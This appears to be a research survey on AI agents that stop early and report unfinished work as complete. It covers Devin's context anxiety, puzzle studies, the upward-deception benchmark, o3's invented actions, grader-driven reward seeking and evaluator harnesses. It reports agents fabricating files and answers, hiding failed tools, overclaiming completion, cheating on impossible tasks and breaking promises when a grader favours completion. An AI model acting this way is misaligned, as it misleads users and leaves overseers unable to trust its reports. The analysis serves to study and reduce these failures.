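The best-known case comes from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. In September 2025 it rebuilt Devin around Claude Sonnet 4.5, then Anthropic's newest model. Marcu (2025), in *Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5*, reported that the model raised Devin's planning performance by 18% and its score on the company's full tests by 12%. The model also managed its own work so differently from earlier models that Cognition had to rethink how Devin was built.

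Cognition described the difficulties in a second post, *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5: Lessons and Challenges*. The company considered Sonnet 4.5 the first model to be aware of its own context window, according to *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025). As the window filled, the model began to summarise its progress and make quicker decisions to finish. Sometimes it took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished even though the window had plenty of room left. It consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, giving very precise but wrong estimates.

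Cognition worked around the problem by turning on a trial mode with a window of 1 million tokens but capping use at 200,000. After using 170,000 tokens, the model would have 830,000 left, rather than the 30,000 it would have had in a 200,000-token window. Cognition reported that the model then behaved normally and stopped taking the shortcuts.

Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* suggests a possible mechanism. Anthropic's servers send Sonnet 4.5 the size of its window at the start, and the number of tokens used and remaining after each tool call. In the larger mode, these messages presumably counted down from a million. Anthropic doesn't connect them with Devin, and they make the model's underestimates more puzzling, because it had been given the correct figure. Perhaps the model was guessing between updates, but Nolan doesn't say how Cognition obtained the estimates.

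The workaround is more informative than the complaints alone because it changed the apparent size of the context window but kept the real limit at 200,000 tokens. Nolan doesn't report how many tasks were left unfinished before and after the change, or what Devin told users about the unfinished work. The account therefore shows that Devin stopped early, but not that it falsely claimed success.

Anthropic acknowledged the tendency to wrap up early in its prompting guide for the Claude 4 models. It advises developers to tell the model when the harness will automatically free up space in the context window, and to add that the model shouldn't stop early because of concerns about its token budget. This only helps if the harness does free up space.

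### Compaction and context resets

A harness can make room in two main ways. Suppose an agent is converting the 40 pages of a website to a new design. It has finished 25 pages and used 170,000 of its 200,000 tokens. With compaction, the harness shortens the record and the same agent carries on. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* explains how Claude Code does this:

1. The harness sends the conversation so far to the model and asks for a summary.
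2. The model keeps design decisions, unsolved bugs and important details of the work, and leaves out repetitive messages and tool output.
3. The harness replaces the conversation with the summary and adds the five files that the agent used most recently.
4. The agent goes on to page 26.

With a context reset, the harness clears the window completely and a new agent takes over:

1. The first agent writes a handoff file that lists the finished pages, the remaining ones and the next step.
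2. The harness ends the session.
3. A new agent starts with an empty window and reads the handoff file. Anthropic's prompting guide suggests that it also read the test results and the history of changes, then run a basic test of the program before adding anything.
4. The new agent goes on to page 26.

Either method can lead an agent to unknowingly report unfinished work as complete. If the contact form on page 14 still doesn't send messages, but the summary or handoff file lists page 14 as finished, the agent may later report that all 40 pages work. Nothing in its context window would contradict that. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says it is hard to know which tokens an agent will need later. The service it describes therefore stores the full log outside the window, where the agent can look up earlier events.

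In a post on long-running coding agents, Anthropic reports that compaction alone wasn't enough for Sonnet 4.5, because context anxiety can persist when an agent continues from a shortened history instead of starting fresh. Anthropic's harness therefore relied on resets, which made it slower and more complicated and used extra tokens.

The timing of the resets may also have mattered. Compaction usually begins when the window is nearly full, so an agent on a long task approaches the limit repeatedly. In Anthropic's harness, each coding agent worked on one feature at a time, with resets between sessions, so many sessions could have ended well before the limit. Anthropic doesn't offer this explanation, and it published no comparison of early and late resets.

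*Scaling Managed Agents* reports that when Anthropic ran the same harness with the next model it tried, Opus 4.5, the premature stops had disappeared and the resets had become "dead weight". The post on coding agents makes a slightly weaker claim, that Opus 4.5 "largely removed" the behaviour. Neither source gives a count. Because of this finding, Anthropic dropped resets from its next harness, which had a separate planner and evaluator, and ran each build as one continuous session with compaction.

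Better training may explain the improvement, but so may the fact that Opus 4.5 didn't see a countdown. According to *Context windows*, only Sonnet 4.5 and a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, receive running token counts automatically. Giving Opus 4.5 the same counts would help separate the two explanations, but Anthropic doesn't report trying this.

### Giving up on the Tower of Hanoi

Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, tried to measure context anxiety with a puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another with the help of a third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes

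*2ⁿ − 1 moves*

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle needs 7 moves with three disks and 4,095 with twelve. The model has to write out every move, so the researchers could estimate the length of a complete answer in advance.

Six models each attempted 270 problems, 30 at each of nine sizes from 2 to 12 disks. Errors in the models' online services removed 35 runs, leaving 1,585. An LLM judge then searched the models' reasoning for remarks that the full answer would be too long to write out. The researchers classed a failure as anxiety-driven when the model abandoned the problem and blamed a lack of room, and as capability-driven when it attempted the problem and got it wrong.

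| Model | Average accuracy | Failures classed as anxiety-driven |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 68% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 64% | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 66% | 41.6% |
| o4-mini | 74% | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 5.1% |

Sonnet 4.5, the model that worried Cognition, is near the bottom. Its accuracy implies about 75 failures, so the 10.7% represents only about eight runs. This result doesn't refute Cognition's account, because the conditions were very different. Devin works through long sessions with many tool calls, and the model gets an update on its remaining tokens after each call. The puzzle required one long answer and no tools, so the model got no such updates.

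The judge's labels are also unreliable. Three people labelled 50 of the reasoning texts. Their consensus agreed only moderately with a panel of six judge models (Cohen's kappa 0.42), and they agreed with one another only slightly better (0.48). Compared with the human consensus, the panel wrongly flagged 21.2% of the texts without such a remark and missed 20.0% of those with one. If 200 of 1,000 texts contained a remark, a detector with these error rates would correctly flag 160 texts and wrongly flag about 170, so more than half of its flags would be false alarms.

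Some of the models that gave up may have been right to do so. Igbinedion and colleagues estimate that each move takes about 25 tokens to write for a Claude model and 13 for the others. A complete answer for 12 disks would then take a Claude model

*4,095 × 25 = 102,375 tokens*

The limit for both Claude models was 64,000. A Claude model that said it couldn't write out the whole answer would have been correct, so "anxiety" is the wrong word. The estimate may be too high, since the paper also reports that Sonnet 4.5 solved 2% of the 12-disk problems. Even if it is, these cases are poor examples of a false belief.

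### Did the models misjudge the length?

Igbinedion and colleagues argue that models give up because they overestimate how many tokens a problem needs. They measured this with a ratio:

*T = estimated tokens / actual tokens*

A value of 1 means the estimate was exact. The most extreme 1% of values at each end were replaced with less extreme ones to limit the influence of outliers. Models overestimated by about 24% in runs where the judge had found anxiety, and underestimated by 19% in the others.

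The estimates came too late to support the argument well. After the model had answered, the researchers showed it the finished solution and asked how many tokens the final answer contained. The ratio therefore measures how well a model counts the tokens in a text it can see. A model that counts badly afterwards might still have estimated the length accurately before it started, or the reverse. To test the explanation, the researchers would have needed an estimate before each attempt.

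A 24% error is also too small to explain many of the decisions. A 10-disk solution has 1,023 moves, which take about 13,300 tokens at 13 tokens per move. A model that overestimated this by 24% would estimate about 16,500 tokens, just over a quarter of the experiment's smallest limit of 60,000. An error of that size makes a feasible answer look too long only if the answer needs more than about 81% of the limit. That could happen with 12 disks, but it is unlikely with 10 unless the model's estimate also included many tokens for reasoning.

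The researchers then estimated how anxiety was related to accuracy:

*accuracy = α + β × anxiety + model effect + disk effect + error*

Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and anxiety comes from the judge's labels. The model and disk effects adjust for some models being better than others and for the puzzle getting harder with more disks. The estimate of β was −0.153, so runs with anxiety were about 15 percentage points less likely to succeed (95% confidence interval roughly 10 to 20 points).

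This is a correlation, and part of it follows by definition, because a model that abandons a puzzle can't solve it. The adjustment also assumes that extra disks affect every model equally. If 8 disks are much harder for one model than for the others, that model may both fail and complain about the length more often, even if the complaints cause none of the failures.

Igbinedion and colleagues also found that correct answers were 54% longer when the model had expressed anxiety. They repeated the study with a second puzzle, in which the model had to find the shortest path across a grid with obstacles. Anxiety was again associated with lower accuracy, but with shorter correct answers. The link between anxiety and lower accuracy is therefore better supported than the link between anxiety and longer answers.

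Neither puzzle resembles an agent's usual work. An agent that can run code could write a few lines that print all 4,095 moves, and one that can edit files could save its answer in pieces. The models that gave up also wrote that the answer was too long to write out, so a user would know it was missing. These runs are closer to honest failure reports than to false claims of success.

### Training a model to keep going

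Igbinedion and colleagues tested whether training could reduce the behaviour. They trained a smaller open model, GPT-OSS-20B, on examples of reasoning that had led to correct solutions, after removing every example in which the judge had found anxiety. As a control, they trained a second copy on the same amount of unfiltered data. Both copies learned only from the reasoning, not from the lists of moves. The table shows the share of problems solved.

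| Task | Before training | Trained without anxious examples | Trained on all correct examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, 3 disks | 96.7% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| Hanoi, 5 disks | 76.7% | 83.3% | 46.7% |
| Hanoi, 7 disks | 3.3% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Path across a 5×5 grid | 3.3% | 30.0% | 23.3% |
| Path across a 7×7 grid | 0.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% |

The control is useful because any training on correct solutions might help, and on the 5×5 grid it did. If each figure covers 30 problems, as the percentages suggest, the original model solved one, the control seven and the filtered version nine. Most of the filtered version's improvement on that grid didn't depend on removing the anxious examples.

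With 5 disks, the filtered version solved two more problems than the original model, which could easily be chance, while the control solved nine fewer. The control's result is the best evidence that the anxious examples did harm, since a model trained on them may learn to quit puzzles it could have solved.

With 7 disks, the rate of detected anxiety fell from 63% to 34%, but accuracy rose only from 3.3% to 6.7%. If those rates are shares of runs, failures in which the model never remarked on the length rose from about a third of all runs to about 60%. Most of the runs in which the model no longer gave up must have ended in a wrong answer.

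A wrong list of moves can be worse for a user than an open admission that the model gave up, because it looks like a finished job. Igbinedion and colleagues caution that efforts to make models more willing to attempt hard problems have to balance this against overconfidence. They did not measure whether the trained model presented more wrong answers as correct.

### Models that manage their own context

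In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) tested four models as agents that use tools and decide for themselves when to compact their context. The agents ran in NOOA, an open-source harness from NVIDIA. They answered 90 questions about US federal finances by searching a large collection of documents, and worked on 22 machine-learning competitions.

In one arrangement, the harness automatically compacted the agent's history when the agent had used 80% of its context budget. In the other, the agent could replace any part of its history with a summary and look up the original later. It could see how full its context was, received a warning near the limit, and was told to consider compacting only once the context was at least 85% full. The researchers then removed that instruction to see when the models would compact on their own.

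| Model | Context budget (tokens) | Median use at first compaction, with the instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 128,000 | About 84% | 29% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 256,000 | 83% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 128,000 | Almost never compacted | 16% |

Without the instruction, Kimi typically began compacting after about 37,000 tokens instead of 108,000. The fourth model, GPT-6.1 Sol, was less sensitive to the change.

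Devoto and colleagues also call early compaction context anxiety, although an agent that compacts early hasn't stopped working. It risks discarding something it will need. With budgets of 128,000 tokens or more, Kimi and DeepSeek scored about 8 points lower without the instruction than when the harness handled compaction. GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 showed no comparable change.

The 8-point loss can't be confidently attributed to early compaction. The comparison is with automatic compaction, so both the timing and who chose what to cut changed. The loss is also only about seven answers out of 90, and Devoto and colleagues warn that small differences may not be significant. Opus 5.5 compacted earliest of all without a similar loss, so early compaction evidently isn't always harmful.

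With a tight budget of 32,000 tokens, Kimi processed 41% fewer input tokens when it managed its own context than when the harness did, and it scored slightly higher (43% against 41%).

Devoto and colleagues point to length penalties in training as a possible cause. Kimi K3's developers used reinforcement learning that penalised overly long runs, which may have taught the model to save tokens even when it has plenty. The explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it, which would require comparing versions of a model trained with and without the penalty. The researchers also don't know how the other three models were trained.

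### Warnings and countdowns in current models

The same study has another result that is closer to the problem Cognition described. Devoto and colleagues gave each agent a budget of 64,000 tokens and tracked what it did after its first warning that the context was nearly full. Opus 5.5, a current model, mostly acknowledged the warning and gave its final answer, while the other models mostly compacted their context and carried on.

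Some of those answers may have been complete, since an agent that has found what it needs has no reason to continue. The warning was also accurate, unlike the estimates in Devin. But Opus 5.5 scored lower when it managed its own context than when the harness did, though the difference disappeared once the budget was large enough. Often answering too soon could explain the lower scores, but so could the way the harness deleted the oldest parts of the record whenever a request exceeded the budget. An agent that rarely compacts would lose more that way. Devoto and colleagues did not report how many of the answers after a warning were wrong.

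Anthropic also lets developers set a token budget for a task on its newer models. The model sees a countdown of the budget and uses it to pace its work and finish in an orderly way. The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Task budgets* warns that if the budget is clearly too small, such as 20,000 tokens for several hours of programming, the model may refuse the task, drastically reduce its scope, or stop early with a partial result. Anthropic now offers the feature on models including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5.

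A bookkeeping error can have a similar effect. Suppose the budget is 100,000 tokens and the agent has used 11,800, so the countdown should stand at 88,200. The developer's program subtracts the 11,800 and sends 88,200 as the remaining budget, along with the full conversation. Anthropic's server then counts the conversation again:

*100,000 − 11,800 − 11,800 = 76,400*

The gap widens as the conversation grows, and Anthropic warns that the model will finish earlier than the real budget requires. The developer's program causes this early finish, although someone reading the trajectory might blame the model for quitting.

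The original problem may have eased for Cognition. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a customer story about Claude Fable 5, describes Cognition as trusting the model to work through the night. This is promotional material, so it is much weaker evidence than a count of unfinished tasks would be.

Agents would still stop prematurely without context anxiety. In the file reviews, the proprietary models left many files unread even though every set of files would have fit in their context windows. A developer who suspects context anxiety can test for it with Cognition's workaround, which makes the window look larger to the agent while keeping the real limit the same. If the agent then finishes more of the same tasks, its estimate of the remaining space was probably contributing to the early stops.

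## Impossible tasks and what training rewards

An agent can't complete some tasks as given, for example because a file doesn't exist or a tool is broken. These tasks are useful for studying false success claims because researchers know in advance that any report of full success will be wrong. They don't need to check a database or defend an answer key.

Infeasible tasks also make models easier to compare. Every run fails, so the share of runs that end in a false success claim equals P(claim | failure), and a stronger model gains no advantage from failing less often. But this share doesn't measure how many false claims users receive in ordinary work, where most tasks are feasible.

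### Broken tools, missing files and decoys

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave agents running on 11 models 200 tasks, each with a built-in obstacle. They call the behaviour they were looking for "upward deception", after employees who hide problems from their managers, and define it as

*Φ(final report, goal) > Φ(trajectory, goal)*

Φ is 1 if the task appears complete and 0 if it doesn't, so the inequality holds only when the final report looks like success and the trajectory shows failure. Despite the name, the definition doesn't require intent to deceive.

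The agents could search the web and list the files in a folder, but many of their file-reading tools returned error messages. GPT-5 judged their final answers. An agent that guessed or made up a file still counted as honest if it said so, or if the file contained a hint that it wasn't real. The table shows how often agents concealed the problem.

| Task | Obstacle | Average of 11 models | GPT-5 |
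|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question from a file | The tools for reading files are broken | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Answer a question from a file | The file opens but lacks the necessary information | 76.4% | 75.0% |
| Answer a question from a file | The file won't open, but a readable one with a similar name is in the same folder | 53.6% | 42.5% |
| Download a document, then do a second task | The agent has no download tool | 72.0% | 72.5% |
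| Download a document, then do a second task | The document doesn't exist | 60.7% | 0% |

The models varied widely. When the reading tools were broken, GPT-4.1 concealed the problem in 27.5% of tasks and Kimi K2 in 97.5%. Smaller differences mean little because there were only about 40 tasks of each type.

When the document didn't exist, agents wrote a fake version and passed it off as the real one in 45% of runs. Some invented whole medical records or policy reports, saved them under the requested file name, and analysed them as if they had downloaded them. When agents hid a failed download and the next question depended on the document, they made up the answer in over 90% of cases, whatever the model.

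In many of these runs, the agent answered the question without mentioning the problem, which is an omission rather than a false claim of success. Some of the files with missing information were only incomplete or ambiguous, so an agent could have drawn a reasonable conclusion from them. Trying a similarly named file can also be sensible if the agent mentions the switch. The clearest cases are those in which the requested document did not exist, because the agent had no way to obtain it.

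### Instructions that made concealment more or less common

Guo and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment with three models that had often concealed problems. Each row below shows the share of concealed problems before and after changing one feature of the instructions. The starting figures differ because the rows cover different tasks.

| Change to the instructions | DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | Kimi K2 | GLM-4.5 |
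|---|---|---|---|
| No required answer format | 87.5% → 47.5% | 95.0% → 72.5% | 87.5% → 52.5% |
| Only the download, without a second task | 90.0% → 70.0% | 90.0% → 76.3% | 62.5% → 60.0% |
| No hints about what the document contains | 90.0% → 90.0% | 90.0% → 88.8% | 62.5% → 70.0% |
| An order not to guess and to report problems | 63.8% → 25.0% | 83.3% → 50.0% | 77.5% → 30.0% |

Developers often require answers in a fixed format so that another program can read them. An agent that must reply with A, B, C or D has no way to report that it couldn't open a file. A developer could add an option for this, but some agents might not use it, just as some AppWorld agents never wrote "fail" in their status field.

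Directly ordering the agents to report problems also helped a lot, but the three models still concealed between a quarter and half of the problems. Removing the second task made agents more likely to mention the failed download, but they fabricated files just as often or slightly more often.

### OpenAI's o3

In the best-known case of invented actions, the research organisation Transluce reported in April 2025 that a pre-release version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, often claimed to have done things it had not, such as running code when it had no tool to do so. OpenAI later acknowledged in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions or said it had completed tasks when it hadn't.

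OpenAI's explanation concerns reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Graders make mistakes, and if one gives a high score to an attempt that only looks successful, training reinforces whatever made it look that way, even when the model's reasoning showed doubt.

A simplified calculation shows how little it takes. Suppose an agent has failed a task. The grader gives 1 point for a success claim that it accepts and nothing for one that it rejects, and it wrongly accepts a false claim with probability g. An honest admission earns a points. Then

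*expected reward for a false claim = g*

*reward for an admission = a*

If training rewards only success, an agent that admits it couldn't complete an impossible task gets no reward, so a false claim of completion earns more reward on average whenever the grader has any chance of accepting it. This holds even if the grader catches 95% of false claims, unless it also penalises the ones it catches.

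### Rewarding admissions of failure

OpenAI's remedy was to raise a on tasks where it could set g to zero. It gave gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in the GPT-5 family, tasks that were partly or entirely infeasible, and rewarded it for honestly admitting that it couldn't complete them. OpenAI had created the obstacles itself, so the grader didn't have to work out whether a claim of full success was true. The tasks came from three areas where earlier models had often misled users:

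- **Coding:** the agent lacked something essential, such as network access or special hardware, or the job was too large for it.
- **Broken tools:** a tool such as the web browser was switched off or returned error codes.
- **Missing input:** the user asked about an image, for example, but the image wasn't there.

OpenAI then compared the new model with o3. The first three rows show the share of deceptive responses, so lower is better. The last row shows how often the model declined to answer questions that had no proper answer, so higher is better.

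| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Web browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |
| AbstentionBench, a set of unanswerable questions | 44% | 53% |

The large improvements came on tests that closely resemble the training tasks. The improvement was much smaller on AbstentionBench, which other researchers designed and which resembles those tasks less. The two models also differ in many other ways, so comparing versions of GPT-5 with and without this training would give a better estimate of its effect.

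The improvement extended to real use. OpenAI ran a monitor on the models' reasoning in a large sample of conversations, and it flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of those from a near-final version of gpt-5-thinking. In tests on internal data, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct and it caught 84% of deceptive cases. If deception is rarer in real conversations than in that data, a larger share of its flags there will be false alarms. The 4.8% and 2.1% figures also cover many kinds of deception, some minor, so they aren't rates of false success claims.

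OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 Thinking for the same deceptive behaviours and for two more that it had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking. One was asking for unnecessary confirmation, which can also be a way to put off work.

A reward for admitting failure can be too generous. Suppose the agent isn't sure whether its work is correct and puts the probability at q. If the grader pays for every admission, the agent earns more by claiming success only when

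*q + (1 − q) × g > a*

With g at 0.2 and a at 0.5, claiming completion earns more expected reward than admitting failure when q is above 0.375. If a rises to 0.9, the threshold becomes 0.875, and an agent that is 80% sure of its work earns more expected reward by reporting failure. OpenAI can limit this problem by rewarding admissions only on tasks it knows to be infeasible, but the model still has to distinguish those tasks from ones that are hard but feasible.

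*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies a similar trade-off in models that had to say whether computer programs were correct or buggy. It calculates that models will start to call correct programs buggy once the expected reward for honesty is more than about 2.2 times the reward for bluffing. At a ratio of 2, two models recognised correct programs about as often after 100 training steps as before (one went from 80% to 79%, the other from 74% to 78%), although one dropped to 65% during training. For an agent, the equivalent mistake would be to give up on tasks it could have finished.

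### GPT-5.6 and the unread files

A year after GPT-5, its successors still gave misleading reports in Smyth and colleagues' study of file reviews. The three GPT-5.6 models left 219 reviews incomplete, and for 205 of these (93.6%), the model's report either claimed the review was complete or didn't mention the gap. Counting these two faults separately shows where the GPT models differ from the other nine models.

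| Reports on incomplete reviews | Three GPT-5.6 models | Nine other models |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit overclaims | 106 (48%) | 303 (55%) |
| Omissions | 99 (45%) | 114 (21%) |
| Admissions | 14 (6%) | 138 (25%) |
| Total | 219 | 555 |

The GPT models made explicitly false claims slightly less often than the others, but their reports were misleading more often because the models rarely mentioned what they had left out.

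This doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI's training failed. In its infeasible tasks, something outside the agent's control prevents success, and an error message often shows this. In the file reviews, the agent could open every file, so to report honestly it has to admit that it did less than the user asked. Training a model to report obstacles may not teach it to report its own shortcuts. It is also uncertain how much of GPT-5's honesty training OpenAI kept for GPT-5.6.

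The difference between the tests can't explain everything, however, because GPT-5 itself often concealed obstacles in the experiment by Guo and colleagues. It concealed broken file-reading tools in 62.5% of tasks, whereas OpenAI had found only 11% of responses deceptive when browsing tools were broken. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because Guo and colleagues counted silence about the error as concealment and often required a fixed answer format.

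Comparing the two kinds of download task is fairer because they used the same harness, judge and type of instruction. GPT-5 never concealed that a document didn't exist, but it concealed the lack of a download tool in 72.5% of tasks. Guo and colleagues credit OpenAI's training for GPT-5's better results on the download tasks. If they are right, the training had a strong effect that depended heavily on the kind of obstacle.

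OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 also gave mixed results. To predict how the main model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would behave, OpenAI had it rewrite the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Sol misrepresented what work it had completed about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 did in the same kind of simulation. The method's estimates typically differ from real rates by a factor of 1.5, so this is a modest change, though comparing two simulations should cancel out some of the error.

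Sol still overstated its success in some simulated coding sessions based on OpenAI's internal work. In one internal case, it edited a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, although its reasoning indicated that this hadn't happened. When a user challenged it, Sol found that the script had been given the expected value instead of computing it.

A variant of the file review could show whether the training taught models only to report obstacles. Half of the agents would be able to open all 221 files in the payments service, while the other half would get an error for 46 of them. If GPT-5.6 disclosed the unread files when it got errors but not when it had chosen to skip them, the training probably taught it to report obstacles but not shortcuts.

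### Competing explanations

Researchers have suggested several reasons why training might produce agents that claim success too readily. More than one could be correct, but each leads to a different prediction.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Graders can't distinguish finished work from work that looks finished | False claims increase during training, especially for work that is hard to check |
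| Training includes too few tasks where honesty and a high score conflict | An agent's honesty changes with its beliefs about what the grader rewards |
| Training favours short runs | Agents stop around the length that training rewarded, even when they have room to continue |
| Agents misjudge their own work | Agents still say they have finished when someone asks them directly |

### Work that only looks finished

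Greenblatt argues mainly for the first explanation in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026). The post describes agents that skip parts of a task, stop early, and write reports that make the work sound complete. Greenblatt calls the underlying tendency "apparent-success-seeking" and attributes it mostly to poor grading of hard-to-check tasks in training. On this view, the models learned various habits that scored well, without necessarily planning to deceive anyone.

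In one example, Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a style that lets tasks be interrupted while they run. The agent added new versions of most functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The agent implemented none of the interruptions and did no testing. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. The agent described the result as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility, which made the missing work sound like a design decision.

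Greenblatt found that agents tended to skip the parts of a task that were difficult and not easy to check with a program. The explanation predicts this, because a grader will notice a failed attempt more easily than a missing one. However, agents are also least able to do the difficult parts, and Greenblatt says it is often unclear whether poor motivation or poor ability is to blame. The observations come from one person's work, mostly with Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on unusually large tasks, and the post gives no overall count.

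Instructions helped only partly. Greenblatt told the agent it could stop only after writing a sentence confirming that it had completed the task and gone through a checklist, but it sometimes wrote this when it wasn't true. A stricter procedure with separate reviewers mostly solved the problem for Opus 4.5 but made the work slower and more bloated.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) provides more direct evidence that grading errors can teach false claims. One language model graded written answers against a list of criteria, and another learned from the scores. The paper reports that as training went on, the second model increasingly claimed that its answers met the criteria, even when a requested derivation or explanation was missing. The grader could still give these answers high scores. To measure the effect, the researchers regraded suspicious answers and required the grader to quote the passage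 that met each criterion.

The first part of the prediction held, though for single answers rather than agent runs. False claims became more common during training with a judge that sometimes rewarded them. Advani's finding that confident closing messages seem to sway LLM judges makes the same process plausible for agents.

The explanation can account for the file reviews if the grader used in training saw only the finished brief. Such a grader couldn't have detected that 46 files were unread, so an assurance of completeness could only have helped the score. A program can easily check which files an agent opened, but AI companies rarely publish enough about their graders for outsiders to tell whether training included that check.

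Greenblatt estimated a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year on comparable tasks and a 45% chance that it would almost disappear, but expected similar behaviour to persist where even experts struggle to judge the work. Greenblatt also noted that Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, still cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks in Anthropic's tests, despite clear instructions not to.

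### What the model believes the grader rewards

As long as graders reward honest, complete work, a model that has learned to please graders behaves just like one that has learned to do what users want. Developers can't tell the two apart from ordinary training results. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what models believed about the grader:

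1. They took two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and company memos.
2. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded completing tasks at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences.
3. Both copies then received a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. They could finish the task only by breaking the promise.

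If a model's honesty didn't depend on the grader, the two copies would keep the promise about equally often. The researchers tested an early and a late version from one of o3's training runs, about 300 times in each condition.

| What the documents said the grader rewards | Promises broken, early version | Promises broken, late version |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

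The odds ratio compares the two conditions on a scale that allows for the different starting rates:

*early version: (0.40 / 0.60) / (0.24 / 0.76) = 2.1*

*late version: (0.87 / 0.13) / (0.09 / 0.91) = 68*

The late version was therefore far more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. After reading the documents that favoured task completion, it broke its promise about as often as it had before reading any. This suggests it was already behaving as though graders rewarded completion over honesty.

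Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code, to check whether later versions of the model had simply absorbed the documents better. They set the grader's preference against those of users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Over the training run, the model increasingly followed the grader's preference over each of the others. Its behavior in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little, so better absorption is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

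The experiment supports the second prediction, but the versions of o3 it tested had received no safety training, so they may have been less honest than the released model. Breaking a promise is also different from claiming that unfinished work is done. A second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying a regulatory report, is somewhat closer to a false success claim and gave a similar pattern.

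The findings also raise a doubt about OpenAI's remedy. Infeasible tasks supply the kind of case that is missing according to this explanation, one where the honest answer differs from the answer that looks successful. But a model could respond by learning to recognise when graders reward an admission. Højmark and colleagues warn that more varied training tasks may not remove the tendency, since a model that correctly predicts the grader's preferences will score well on those too.

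GPT-5's uneven honesty about the two kinds of download task is compatible with that, but it doesn't show that the model was thinking about graders. A better test would be to measure the same model's sensitivity to the grader before and after honesty training.

### Early stopping and mistaken beliefs

Greenblatt suspects that early stopping comes partly from length penalties in training and from limits that cut off long training runs. Opus 4.5 often finished just before its 200,000-token context window was full. Opus 4.6, with a 1-million-token window, tended to stop early after about 500,000 to 700,000 tokens. Greenblatt also found that agents treated a stated budget as a reason to finish, even when they had plenty left.

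The two models stopped at very different lengths, so they hadn't both learned the same fixed limit. They could still have learned different limits, because each had its own training. To test this, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with different limits and see whether their stopping points changed to match.

Pressure to keep runs short can explain why an agent stops, but not why it says the work is complete. An agent could save just as many tokens by writing "I converted 25 of the 40 pages." The pressure would lead to false claims only if the grader also gave a better score to a report that hid the missing pages than to an honest one, so this explanation depends partly on the first.

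The last possibility is that the agent believes it has finished. Greenblatt found that when asked "did you complete the full instructions?", the agent typically replied at once that it hadn't. This is evidence against that explanation, but the question may have prompted the agent to check its work or hinted that something was wrong. Greenblatt notes that agents sometimes take a request to look for problems as a sign that problems exist. Asking the same question after tasks the agent had completed would show how often it wrongly says it hasn't finished.

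Misjudgment can't explain some premature declarations of completion, because the trajectories show that the agent had evidence of failure before it wrote its answer. In the runs that Guo and colleagues examined, an agent's search of a file could print "Dose found: None", and the agent would then give a specific dose with a plausible explanation. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 often stated in its reasoning that it would answer as though it had made changes that it hadn't been able to make.

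GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning was harder to interpret. In the cases OpenAI reviewed, the reasoning mentioned that the tools weren't working but often treated the problem as temporary or included a plan to disclose it. The final answer could still present unverified work as complete. A monitor that read only the reasoning missed these cases because the false claim first appeared in the message to the user.

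## Building software with a separate evaluator

Developers who can't retrain a model can still change the harness so that the agent no longer decides alone when its work is finished. Anthropic has published two such harnesses for building whole applications, a job that can take hours and fill several context windows.

### Sessions that mistake progress for completion

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes how Opus 4.5 behaved when given only a short request, such as "build a clone of claude.ai", to work on over many sessions. Each session began with no memory of the last. The agent tended to attempt the whole app at once and often ran out of context with a feature half built. Later in a project, an agent starting a new session would see that some features already worked and declare the job done.

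Code shows what exists, but not what the user wanted and never got. The remedy was to write that down at the start:

1. In the first session, the agent expands the request into a list of over 200 features and marks every one as failing. It also writes a script that starts the app, opens a file for progress notes, and saves a first version in Git, which records every change to the code.
2. Each later session begins with the notes, the recent changes and the feature list. The agent starts the app and tests something basic, such as whether a new chat gets a reply, so that it doesn't build on top of a fault.
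3. The agent chooses the most important feature still marked as failing and works only on that.
4. It tests the feature in a browser, as a user would, and changes the mark to passing.
5. It saves the code with a description of the change and updates the notes.

Each item on the list includes its own test. For a button that starts a new chat, the agent has to click it, then confirm that a new conversation opens with the welcome screen and appears in the sidebar.

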